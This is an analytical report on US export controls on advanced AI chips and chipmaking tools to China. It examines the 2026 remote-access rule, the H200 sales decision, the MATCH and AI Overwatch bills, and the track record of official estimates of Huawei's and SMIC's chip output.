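The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Neither body issues licences for chips, and the 2018 Act doesn't name the Treasury among the departments it tells Commerce to consult. WilmerHale takes the wording as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

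*Scoop* (Caputo and Curi, 2026), a second Axios report, describes how the split developed, based on six unnamed sources. It reports that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and Kessler held it up. It also reports that in May officials received a highly classified memo about Nvidia's chief executive and a Megaspeed employee whom US intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. Commerce declined to comment immediately on most of these claims. The day after the announcement, Trump said he understood both sides and suggested that Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

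If this account is roughly right, the officials who used the intelligence were not the ones who normally run the controls. That is plausible, because the National Security Council's staff receive reports from all the intelligence agencies and the Treasury has its own intelligence office, while Commerce has to rely on what other agencies share with it. The Treasury and the council may have had better information, or have given it more weight because they weren't responsible for trade relations with China in the same way. But the foundry provisions are so technical that BIS's engineers probably worked on them too, even if the announcement implies otherwise. BIS's leaders may have chosen its wording to make clear that the rule wasn't their idea.

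The timing also suggests that the evidence alone wasn't enough to produce the rule. According to Curi and Caputo's sources, White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce about Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025. The rule appeared only after the affair had become a public scandal and Nvidia's chief executive had resigned. VOA quotes Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, who thinks the scandal drove the rule.

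All the intelligence in these reports concerns the diversion of American chips and access to them abroad. Nothing public connects the November rule to an estimate of what Huawei or SMIC can make. Even the rule's strongest supporters didn't want to end every sale to China. On 20 November Bessent said "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), although the January 2026 licensing policy still allowed Chinese companies to apply for H200s.

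### Bills on allied chipmaking tools

American controls on chipmaking tools are much less effective if Dutch and Japanese companies can sell similar tools to China. The 2018 Act directs the President to seek matching controls from other countries "to the extent possible". When BIS extended its rules to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, and continued to negotiate with them.

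American officials have used an intelligence assessment in such negotiations before. During Trump's first term, a Chinese customer had ordered one of ASML's EUV machines, and the US couldn't block the sale directly because the machine contained too little American technology. American officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed and ASML never shipped the machine, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter that opposes the act. The US was also applying diplomatic pressure, so it is impossible to say how much the assessment contributed.

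The Senate version of the MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give the US 150 days to get comparable controls from its allies, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would materially harm US security, Commerce would have to impose American controls on the allies' companies. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that these controls would also cover repairs, software updates and technical support at designated Chinese plants, and that BIS would have a policy of refusing licences. The bill names Huawei, SMIC and YMTC among the companies of concern. The House version allows 240 days, and Amuse on X reports that it would not let officials accept allied rules with a weaker practical effect.

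Congress has also considered a test that would write an assessment of Chinese industry into law. H.R. 8170, a text on chipmaking tools that went before a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April, would have agencies identify "key chokepoint" tools and components. The agencies would need to develop a method for determining that no country of concern makes a tool in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. An amendment filed in June in the U.S. House of Representatives compares Chinese tools with those sold by the US and its allies. Both texts give light sources for DUV machines, lasers, and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place as examples of possible chokepoints.

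This is essentially the foreign-availability test applied to tools, and it would make an accurate assessment more important. If agencies decided that Yuliangsheng's DUV machine was comparable to ASML's and that Chinese plants were receiving it in volume, ASML's machine might no longer count as a chokepoint. If they underestimated the Chinese machine, ASML could lose sales to controls protecting an advantage that had already disappeared. The agencies would also have to define "high volume", which presumably wouldn't include a prototype or a single machine on trial at SMIC.

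The Dutch government objects mainly to losing control over its own policy. "The Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has a stake in the dispute, but *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the Dutch government thinks the bill goes too far. Zhang reports that ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 sales to come from China, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025, and that its chief financial officer thinks the restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. The bill's sponsors reply that American toolmakers already bear the cost of the controls while foreign competitors take the orders.

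In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8, one of several bills it advanced while the administration was holding back on major new controls (Bloomberg Law, *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House*, 2026). Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill but hadn't yet released the final text. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the act with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

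## What part did Huawei's output play in the H200 decision?

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The next day, the press reported that US officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" of its best AI chips in 2026. Six months earlier, the Commerce Department had told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 in 2025. The decision is the clearest public case in which US officials seem to have used an assessment of Chinese chipmaking to loosen an export control. But the evidence for the higher figure is thin, and Trump had other reasons to approve the sales.

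### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the administration blocked exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to Feith, the chip's high memory bandwidth made it useful for running AI models at scale. In July the administration reversed the decision.

The Commerce Department gave its estimate of 200,000 chips in June, between these two decisions. The administration loosened a control about a month after its officials told Congress that Huawei could make very few chips. The administration may have had a higher private estimate by then, but no public evidence shows this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for the change for months.

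The reversal had little commercial effect. Nvidia later reported H20 sales of only about $50 million on its third-quarter earnings call, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot*. A Bloomberg article reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2025) said China had shunned the chip. So officials already had some evidence before the H200 decision that Beijing might turn down American chips.

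### Nvidia's case

In 2025 Nvidia gave the government the report on Huawei that The Wire China later reviewed. It mainly claimed that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave Huawei "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". It also predicted that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of China, but gave no date for this and didn't discuss how much weaker Huawei's chips were than Nvidia's.

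Nvidia's own figures don't support the claim about world demand. Nvidia expected SMIC to be making 50,000 Ascend 910Cs a month by the end of 2026, or 600,000 a year. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, estimates that the US will have produced the equivalent of more than 60 million 910Cs across 2025 and 2026, an average of more than 30 million a year. Huawei's output at the rate Nvidia expected would be about 2 per cent of that average.

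The prediction about sales is more plausible, and Huawei could reinvest the revenue. But gaining customers wouldn't immediately get Huawei the memory, chipmaking tools and better yields it needs to increase production.

### What officials reportedly concluded

Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December, a few days after meeting Huang in Washington. The sales would go to "approved customers", and the US government would take 25 per cent. Trump said that he had told Xi Jinping and that Xi had responded favourably, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025).

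The link to Huawei's output comes from an anonymous source cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Reprieve for Nvidia's H200 Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). The source, who was familiar with the deliberations, said Trump had concluded that selling the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered comparable systems. Officials had considered everything from selling China no AI chips to selling it all of them and overwhelming Huawei. They settled on the H200, which they thought would keep American customers 18 months ahead and encourage Chinese developers to build on American technology.

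Officials had focused on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which they thought performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, a system of 72 Blackwell chips. This is reasonable in terms of peak computing power. With 384 chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,800 each, a CloudMatrix has about 1.6 times the peak of 72 Blackwells at the average TPP used earlier (42,667). But it needs more than five times as many chips, so Huawei could build only about 520 of these systems a year if it made 200,000 910Cs. The comparison therefore matters much more if Huawei can make millions of chips, as the officials had reportedly concluded.

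The White House didn't confirm the number. According to Tom's Hardware, a spokesman told Bloomberg only that the administration was committed to "the dominance of the American tech stack" without compromising national security. Axios took its claim about Huawei's systems from Bloomberg, so all these accounts seem to go back to one unnamed person.

### Was "a few million" realistic?

The June figure was a ceiling for all Ascend chips in 2025, and the December figure was for 910Cs in 2026, so they may not measure the same thing. Even so, if "a few million" means 3 million, officials expected Huawei's capacity to grow fifteenfold in a year. Huawei itself was reportedly preparing to make 600,000.

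Rhodium Group attributes much of the disagreement about 2025 to the dies that TSMC made for Huawei. Those dies can't explain the December figure, because even by the highest count there were only enough for about 1.1 million 910Cs, and Huawei had already used many of them.

One possible explanation is that the estimate looked only at wafers, which could give a few million chips without very strange assumptions. At nine finished 910Cs per wafer, the figure used earlier, 3 million chips a year would take about 28,000 wafers a month, less than half the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have in 2026.

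But each 910C also needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 3 million would need 24 million stacks even if none were ruined in packaging. Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million before the US controls, and Huawei had used most of its share. Even 2 million 910Cs would have needed 16 million stacks, more than the original stockpile. Forecasts for Chinese HBM production in 2026 ranged from about 2 million to 7 million stacks. The officials may have left memory out of their estimate, or someone may have reported dies as chips, but these are guesses without the officials' calculation.

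### The replies from supporters of controls

Gregory Allen, an export-control expert who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Huawei is a threat, "but not in the way Nvidia is claiming". He objected to comparing numbers of chips when Nvidia's are much better. He also thought Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress and hoped officials would be more careful about accepting its figures.

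For the sake of argument, McGuire assumed very high Huawei output of 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still found that Nvidia's lead would grow. The Institute for Progress expected US designers to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300s in 2026, or about 34 million 910Cs. The officials' figure of 3 million 910Cs would be roughly 9 per cent of that, so even if they were right, Huawei was nowhere near able to supply the world.

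McGuire also pointed out that Nvidia owes much of its lead to US controls on chipmaking tools, which have made it harder for China to produce AI chips.

Pottinger testified to the House the day before the new H200 rule took effect. He attacked Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI", arguing that Beijing wouldn't be spending so heavily on chips if that were true. He quoted Tang Jie, chief scientist at the Chinese AI company Zhipu, who had said a few days earlier that the gap with the US "might even be widening". Pottinger wanted Congress to reverse the H200 decision and leave Beijing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars reinventing what the US already had.

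Feith objected that the H200 is "far beyond anything China can produce at scale". The South China Morning Post, citing the research firm Bernstein, similarly reported that the H200's TPP of 15,832 was higher than that of any Chinese chip then on the market. It is about 24 per cent higher than the 910C's. The difference in use may be larger because the H200 has faster memory and better software.

### Would H200s replace Huawei's chips or add to them?

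David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and other supporters of the sales saw them as a way to compete with Huawei. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* describes the decision the same way. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems in volume was "a fact", and cited Chinese models that developers had optimised for domestic chips.

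Whether H200 sales would take business from Huawei depends heavily on how many chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million AI chips and Huawei can make 3 million. In that case, a company that buys an H200 probably buys one fewer chip from Huawei, so Huawei loses revenue and China's total computing power rises only slightly. If Huawei can make only 500,000, it still sells every chip, and nearly every H200 adds to China's computing power.

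The officials' reported estimate is close to the first case. Most published estimates are much closer to the second, and in September 2026 Huawei said it couldn't meet demand. The US still gets some benefit from the sales during a shortage, since Nvidia earns money and Chinese developers keep using Nvidia's software. But in the short term, a shortage means the sales would strengthen Chinese AI companies more than they would weaken Huawei.

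### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026, when it moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, the chip had to be on sale in the United States already, and the exporter had to meet a long list of conditions in the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security:

- The exports could not delay any American customer's order or use foundry capacity needed for chips for American customers.
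- The computing power sent to China and Macau, measured in TPP, could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to US customers in the same product.
- Military users and companies on the Entity List could not buy the chips or use them remotely.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, and the exporter had to name remote users from China and six other countries.
- A cloud provider using the chips could not pass on models trained on them to users it hadn't disclosed, unless BIS agreed.
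- An independent laboratory in the US had to test a sample from each shipment.

The relaxed policy applied only to exports from the United States, but TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore had to bring the chips into the US first, where they faced a 25 per cent tariff, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The government collected its share through this tariff.

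BIS cited American technological superiority and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" in explaining the rule, but did not mention Huawei, SMIC or Chinese production. It came closest when it said the conditions should keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. But the limit on exports depends on American sales, regardless of how many chips Huawei makes. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could seek licences for up to 500,000 to China.

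The regulations already allowed case-by-case review under one of the affected controls if a foreign-made item performed the same function and didn't need a licence under that control. BIS instead added a separate provision for the H200, so it didn't have to show that a Huawei chip was a substitute. It may have had legal reasons for this, since US rules can also cover Huawei's chips if they were produced with American technology.

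Kessler's public explanation was also about American industry. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, he said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Did the assessment drive the decision?

The assessment probably played some part. Nvidia had been telling the government about Huawei's capacity, the anonymous account is detailed, and the officials' reported conclusion fits the policy they chose. If Huawei could make large numbers of systems as good as Nvidia's, blocking sales of an older Nvidia chip would have achieved little.

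There is much less evidence that Trump would have decided differently if the estimate had stayed at 200,000. He had allowed the H20 a month after officials gave that figure. He justified the H200 decision by saying it would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. He was also trying to maintain a trade truce with Xi. According to Advisor Perspectives, some officials saw the H200 as a compromise because Nvidia had first asked to sell a version of Blackwell. This suggests there was bargaining over how much to allow.

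The person who spoke to Bloomberg may also have wanted to defend the decision. A high estimate of Huawei's output makes the sales look less risky, and an anonymous official can cite one without showing the calculation. It would help to know which officials produced the estimate, when they did so, and whether the intelligence agencies agreed with it. If officials wrote it before Trump made up his mind, there would be much better evidence that it influenced him.

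### Beijing keeps the chips out

Within a week of the announcement, Sacks said that China was rejecting the H200 in favour of domestic chips. US officials continued to work on the terms, and in March 2026 they were considering a limit of 75,000 chips per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

China hadn't received any H200s by April, according to Feith. He thought some officials in Beijing might want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips. Others might have been waiting for Blackwells, or might already have had access to better chips through smuggling and foreign data centres.

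In July Kessler told Congress there had been "very few shipments" compared with the number of licences. BIS had approved about $10 billion of H200 sales by then, according to Legis1. Kessler also said BIS had screened buyers, refused some orders and made inspections a condition of sale, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026). He didn't say whether any inspections had taken place. The foundation, which favours tighter controls, argued that even a few chips could help the Chinese military and give China time to develop its own chips.

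Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, though Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this may include other chips of the same generation. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips and that its forecast included no further sales of them. It gave no reason. BIS had just issued its rule on foreign data centres, and Nvidia was under heavy political pressure, so Beijing's restrictions may not have been the only cause.

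Reuters reported that month that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000. By TPP, the chips in Hong Kong equal about 740,000 910Cs, roughly the Institute for Progress's highest estimate of Huawei's entire output in 2025. Chinese companies needed that computing power at the time.

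Beijing's refusal probably meant that it would accept a shortage so that Huawei and other Chinese designers kept their customers. It is hard to believe that Beijing was confident in Chinese supply, because Huawei had admitted that it couldn't meet demand. Some Chinese analysts thought the shortage would be manageable. One told Tao that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips could already handle many of the tasks involved in running models, and another said a long halt in Nvidia's shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips.

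Emily Harding of CSIS says some American policymakers now feel misled by the argument that selling chips to China would hold back its industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). But the policy was never fully tested, because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

By late November, officials were talking mainly about diversion. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the existing restrictions were enough. On 29 November Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said controls would have to be "tightened up" if the most advanced chips turned out to have reached China. He also promised closer scrutiny of the next generation, according to The Straits Times' *US to tighten controls if chips reached China*. Trump said the same day that China shouldn't have Blackwells. Neither man announced an end to the H200 policy.

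Huang told the Senate on 3 December that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the best chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This part of *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) gives general principles for US policy and doesn't repeat the claim that Huawei could supply the world.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, the same month as Trump's announcement. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January. Mast modelled the bill on Congress's power to review foreign arms sales. He argued that advanced chips would help the Chinese military, an argument that depends little on how many chips Huawei makes.

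Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports* reports that the bill, as introduced, would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and would let Congress block a licence with a joint resolution. The President can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds majorities to stop a sale he supported. The bill would also write some of the January rule's security conditions into law, making it harder for a later administration to drop them.

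Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren sponsored the Senate version, which Banks got into the Senate's defence bill in July. The White House added provisions on Chinese access to foreign data centres but hadn't endorsed the act by mid-November, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026). The version heading for the final defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

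Opponents of new restrictions still cite Huawei's output. A former congressman argued in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that Congress should ask what new restrictions would accomplish, given that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026. He compared them with the 1998 satellite controls, which he had voted for and which led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. His warning about lost markets is fair, but the shipment figure is a weaker argument against a ban on Blackwells. Huawei's Ascend 950 has less than a fifth of the average Blackwell's TPP, so China can't replace Blackwells by buying the same number of chips from Huawei.

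In 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded Congress to drop the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act, a Banks bill, would have given American buyers priority. The Overwatch Act has got further. According to Eastland, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final package. Both houses still had to pass the package.

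## How accurate have past assessments been?

US officials have rarely made public statements about Chinese chipmaking specific enough to check later, but four episodes since 2002 allow at least a partial check. In the first, the government's auditors were roughly right. Later official statements seem less accurate, although how accurate they were often depends on exactly what the officials meant.

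### The auditors' report of 2002

In April 2002 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) reported in *Export Controls* that China's best chip plants were one generation or less behind the state of the art. It said Chinese plants had reached 0.18 microns (180 nm) in 2001, when American ones were at 0.13. GAO estimated that the gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years in 1986 to two years or less.

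GAO's evidence was unusually direct. Its auditors spoke to more than 170 people, toured two plants in China and met SMIC's managers. The Defense Department doubted that China had advanced as far as GAO reported, and cited an SMIC press release and a 2001 RAND study. But the RAND study used industry data from 1997, when, by GAO's figures, Chinese plants were still making chips with 0.8-micron features.

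A senior Commerce official had told GAO's auditors that the practice was to keep China at least two generations behind. If GAO's finding was correct, the controls had already failed to do so. The departments that ran the controls replied that maintaining a two-generation gap had never been their policy.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China's most advanced company could make 65 nm chips while American companies were making 45 nm ones, still a gap of about one generation. This suggests that the 2002 measurement was about right, though GAO relied partly on SMIC's own data both times. Anyone who had extended the trend of the 1990s would have wrongly expected China to catch up by 2008.

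The gap at the frontier was also a poor measure of how many advanced chips China made. GAO cited an industry estimate that only about 7 per cent of the chips made in China in 2006 were within a generation of the state of the art. GAO was probably also too optimistic about Chinese toolmakers. It wrote in 2008 that they might soon supply some machines for making nearly state-of-the-art chips, but CSIS's sources said that SMIC's 7 nm plant was still short of American etching and deposition machines in 2024.

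### The 7 nm surprise of 2022

The next surprise came when the teardown firm TechInsights reported, in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, that SMIC appeared to have made a bitcoin-mining machine's processor with 7 nm technology. It was the most advanced SMIC product the firm had seen. According to SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs*, MinerVa, the company behind the machine, said the chip had been in production since July 2021, so the public evidence came a year after production began.

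Nothing public shows whether US intelligence agencies had noticed SMIC's progress on 7 nm earlier. Analysts did know that SMIC had been working on 7 nm for a long time, as TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* points out, and BIS had aimed its 2020 restrictions on SMIC at processes of 10 nm and below. But BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that it wasn't clear what the Commerce Department had allowed American companies to sell to SMIC since then.

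Over one six-month period, BIS approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC and denied fewer than 1 per cent of licences, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Demands Commerce's BIS Verify SMIC is Not Violating U.S. Export Controls*. The committee's log of unanswered requests, *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023), records that when it asked for more information about sales to SMIC, BIS sent a two-page letter and none of the licensing data. Without that data, lawmakers couldn't judge how much BIS should have foreseen.

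Private analysts were more accurate on some points than on others. SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC could use almost all its 14 nm equipment for 7 nm chips and could eventually make them in very large volumes. That has held up fairly well, as CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month in early 2025. The title of TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* was wrong if taken literally. SMIC lacked the most advanced Western machines but had many older Dutch and American ones.

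### Raimondo and the Mate 60

In late August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. A teardown found a Chinese-made 7 nm processor inside. On 14 September the chairs of several House committees wrote to BIS that reports of the chip suggested a violation of US export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023).

Five days later Raimondo told a House hearing that she was upset about the phone. She said the only good news was that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", according to the House transcript. In early October she called the reports "incredibly disturbing" and told a Senate committee that she needed "different tools", as Fortune (2023) reported. The following March, BIS head Alan Estevez still described SMIC's process as "low-yield", according to South China Morning Post's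 *Chinese chip maker SMIC 'potentially' broke US law*.

Raimondo's statement was about the evidence she had, so it may have been true when she made it, but it was a poor guide to the next two years. Peng reports in *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025; Huawei retakes top spot* that Huawei shipped 46.7 million phones in China in 2025, more than any other company. The figures aren't broken down by processor. If every phone had a chip the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020, and SMIC's yield was between 50 and 70 per cent, SMIC would have needed 12,000 to 17,000 wafers a month. The true number was probably lower, because Huawei doesn't put its best processor in every phone. Even half as many chips would be production at scale by most definitions.

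Estevez may well have been right about yield, especially for large AI dies. But low yield mainly makes each chip more expensive. A company with enough wafers, government support and customers who can't easily buy elsewhere can still make millions of chips.

### The 200,000 estimate

In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Most later figures are much higher, but they mainly count shipments rather than production. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* cites the research firm IDC's finding that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million from all Chinese suppliers. The Decoder reported that SemiAnalysis had projected 805,000, up from 507,000 in 2024.

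Some other evidence points to lower numbers. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, which reposts a Bloomberg report, says Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. That implies it made about 300,000 of this model in 2025. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, 136 per cent more than in 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about 900,000. If Huawei accounted for half of that total, it shipped about 450,000.

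Huawei's revenue offers another rough check. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts Huawei's 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That would be $37,500 a chip if Huawei sold 200,000, or about $9,200 if it sold 812,000. A price of $37,500 seems high for a chip weaker than an H100, unless the revenue includes complete systems.

Huawei probably shipped between two and four times as many chips as the 200,000 Kessler said it could make. But dies made by TSMC could account for all the Ascend chips Huawei made that year, so the shipments don't show how many China made. If officials had left chips with TSMC dies out of the estimate, 200,000 could have been accurate or even too high. It isn't clear from any published account of the hearing whether they did.

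Kessler's estimate can reasonably be defended. He gave a limit and warned that China was "catching up quickly", as Bloomberg Law reported, and officials have to make decisions before the year's shipments are known. A fourfold error doesn't matter for some decisions, since Huawei couldn't have supplied the world's data centres with either 200,000 or 800,000 chips, but it matters a great deal when judging how large a data centre Chinese companies could build. The limit was also useful only to people who knew what it covered, and anyone who took it as a limit on what Huawei could sell would have been badly misled.

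### Why the estimates go wrong

Secrecy is the most obvious cause. MinerVa didn't name the company that made its chip, and Huawei doesn't publish its yields. Beijing has also limited what American inspectors can see. In 2002 a Commerce official testified that the Chinese government set the schedule for checks on how buyers used American goods, and GAO reported a backlog of 700 checks. Secrecy can also hide failures, so it doesn't always lead to underestimates.

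Late evidence usually makes estimates too low while an industry is growing. The RAND data was about five years old when the Defense Department cited it, and a year passed between the first MinerVa chips and the teardown. Late evidence can also make an estimate too high if China is using up a stockpile. For example, an analyst who counted Huawei's foreign memory in early 2025 and assumed a continuing supply would have overestimated chip production in 2026.

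People also mistake a first chip for mass production and planned capacity for output. GAO's 2002 figure for SMIC, 45,000 wafers a month, was planned capacity. Tom's Hardware reports a more recent goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within two years and half a million by 2030. People tend to repeat such targets later as estimates. In 2023 officials made the opposite mistake and gave too little weight to a phone that was already on sale.

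Companies with something to gain supply many of the numbers, but their estimates aren't always skewed in the direction that would help them. Nvidia wanted Huawei to look formidable, and estimated that Huawei would sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026). That was 23 per cent above IDC's count, but much closer to it than Kessler's figure was. For 2024, Nvidia's estimate of 200,000 to 450,000 was lower than SemiAnalysis's 507,000. Nvidia's bigger mistake was to present sales of chips with TSMC dies as evidence of what China could make.

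Huawei has reasons to look strong, and it claims that its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei based this claim on its own data and conceded in its press release that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. IDC estimated that Nvidia shipped 2.7 times as many chips as Huawei in China in 2025, although the balance may have changed since.

Political pressure is harder to demonstrate. Each assessment suited the policy of the time. In 2002 the Defense Department was defending its licensing decisions. Raimondo was under attack from Congress, and Kessler was defending the controls while asking for a record budget. In December 2025 unnamed officials reportedly thought Huawei could make "a few million" of its best chips in 2026, just as Trump was allowing H200 sales. No public evidence shows that anyone altered an estimate to suit a policy. Officials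 may have shaded their estimates, or they may have chosen policies that fit what they already believed.

### Is there a bias?

Five assessments seem to have been wrong, each either too high or too low. GAO's 2002 finding was roughly right, and officials had published no estimate for the MinerVa chip.

| Assessment | Apparent error | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department on China's chip plants, 2002 | Too low | The newest plants weren't yet running at full capacity |
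| GAO on Chinese chipmaking tools, 2008 | Too high | It said only that some tools might soon be good enough |
| Raimondo on 7 nm production, 2023 | Too low | She described the evidence, not SMIC's capacity |
| Kessler on Huawei's AI chips, 2025 | Too low | He may have left out chips with foreign dies |
| Unnamed officials on Huawei's AI chips in 2026 | Too high | The figure comes from one anonymous source |

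The last estimate looks too high because Huawei shipped only 572,000 AI chips of all types in the first half of 2026, and Epoch AI expected 1.5 million for the year.

Three of the five assessments were too low. If high and low errors were equally likely, at least three of five would be low half the time, so this is no evidence of a consistent bias. The sample also isn't random. People look up what officials had said after a Chinese breakthrough leads to headlines and hearings, but when China misses a target, hardly anyone checks who had expected China to meet it. The four yearly assessments that the Director of National Intelligence had to give Congress between 2023 and 2026 would make a much better sample, but the law didn't require them to be published.

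### Has anyone audited how BIS measures its results?

GAO reviewed the government's assessments in 2002 and found few. The Commerce Department hadn't completed a study of the foreign availability of chipmaking equipment since 1987. Companies hadn't asked for a new one, because the previous study had taken years and was out of date when it appeared. Neither Commerce nor Defense had assessed the combined effect of years of chip-technology exports to China. Many licences limited what a Chinese plant could make with the equipment, but US officials in China hadn't inspected any of that equipment in five years. Both departments replied that their existing process was sufficient.

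By 2008 the departments still hadn't done the formal assessments. But GAO accepted that Commerce had met the intent of its recommendation, because Commerce now used information on foreign availability when choosing what to control. Commerce had also set up an office for such studies. The Defense Department had dropped its own requirement for a yearly study of cumulative effects.

Between fiscal 2002 and 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, 903 of which required an inspection after delivery. The inspections remained hard to judge because Commerce wouldn't let GAO publish how many it had carried out, saying the number would help smugglers. Both audits examined whether the agencies had done the necessary analysis and checks, but neither compared a BIS forecast of Chinese output with actual output.

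At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Johnson of Texas asked Kessler what metrics BIS would use to show its effectiveness. According to Nimitz Tech's summary, he answered that BIS needed more enforcement staff. Another member asked whether the controls were limiting China's access to chips for military use. Kessler said they were and cited public statements by Chinese company officials. Those statements may have been true, but companies that want the controls relaxed also have a reason to complain about them.

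## Have the controls slowed Chinese chipmaking?

US export controls have probably slowed China's production of advanced AI chips, but nobody can measure by how much, because we can't observe how many China would have made without them. The controls have also given Beijing and Chinese companies more reason to replace foreign suppliers, which could raise production later. Much of the public argument relies on evidence about something other than chip production. For example, a strong Chinese AI model is weak evidence of what Chinese chip plants can make if its developer trained it on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. It therefore helps to ask separately how many chips China makes, how many chips Chinese companies can use (including smuggled and rented ones), and how good their models are.

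### What would China have made anyway?

Low Chinese output doesn't prove that the controls work. Advanced chips are so hard to make that some companies gave up even though no controls restricted them. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that could buy any machine on the market, stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018.

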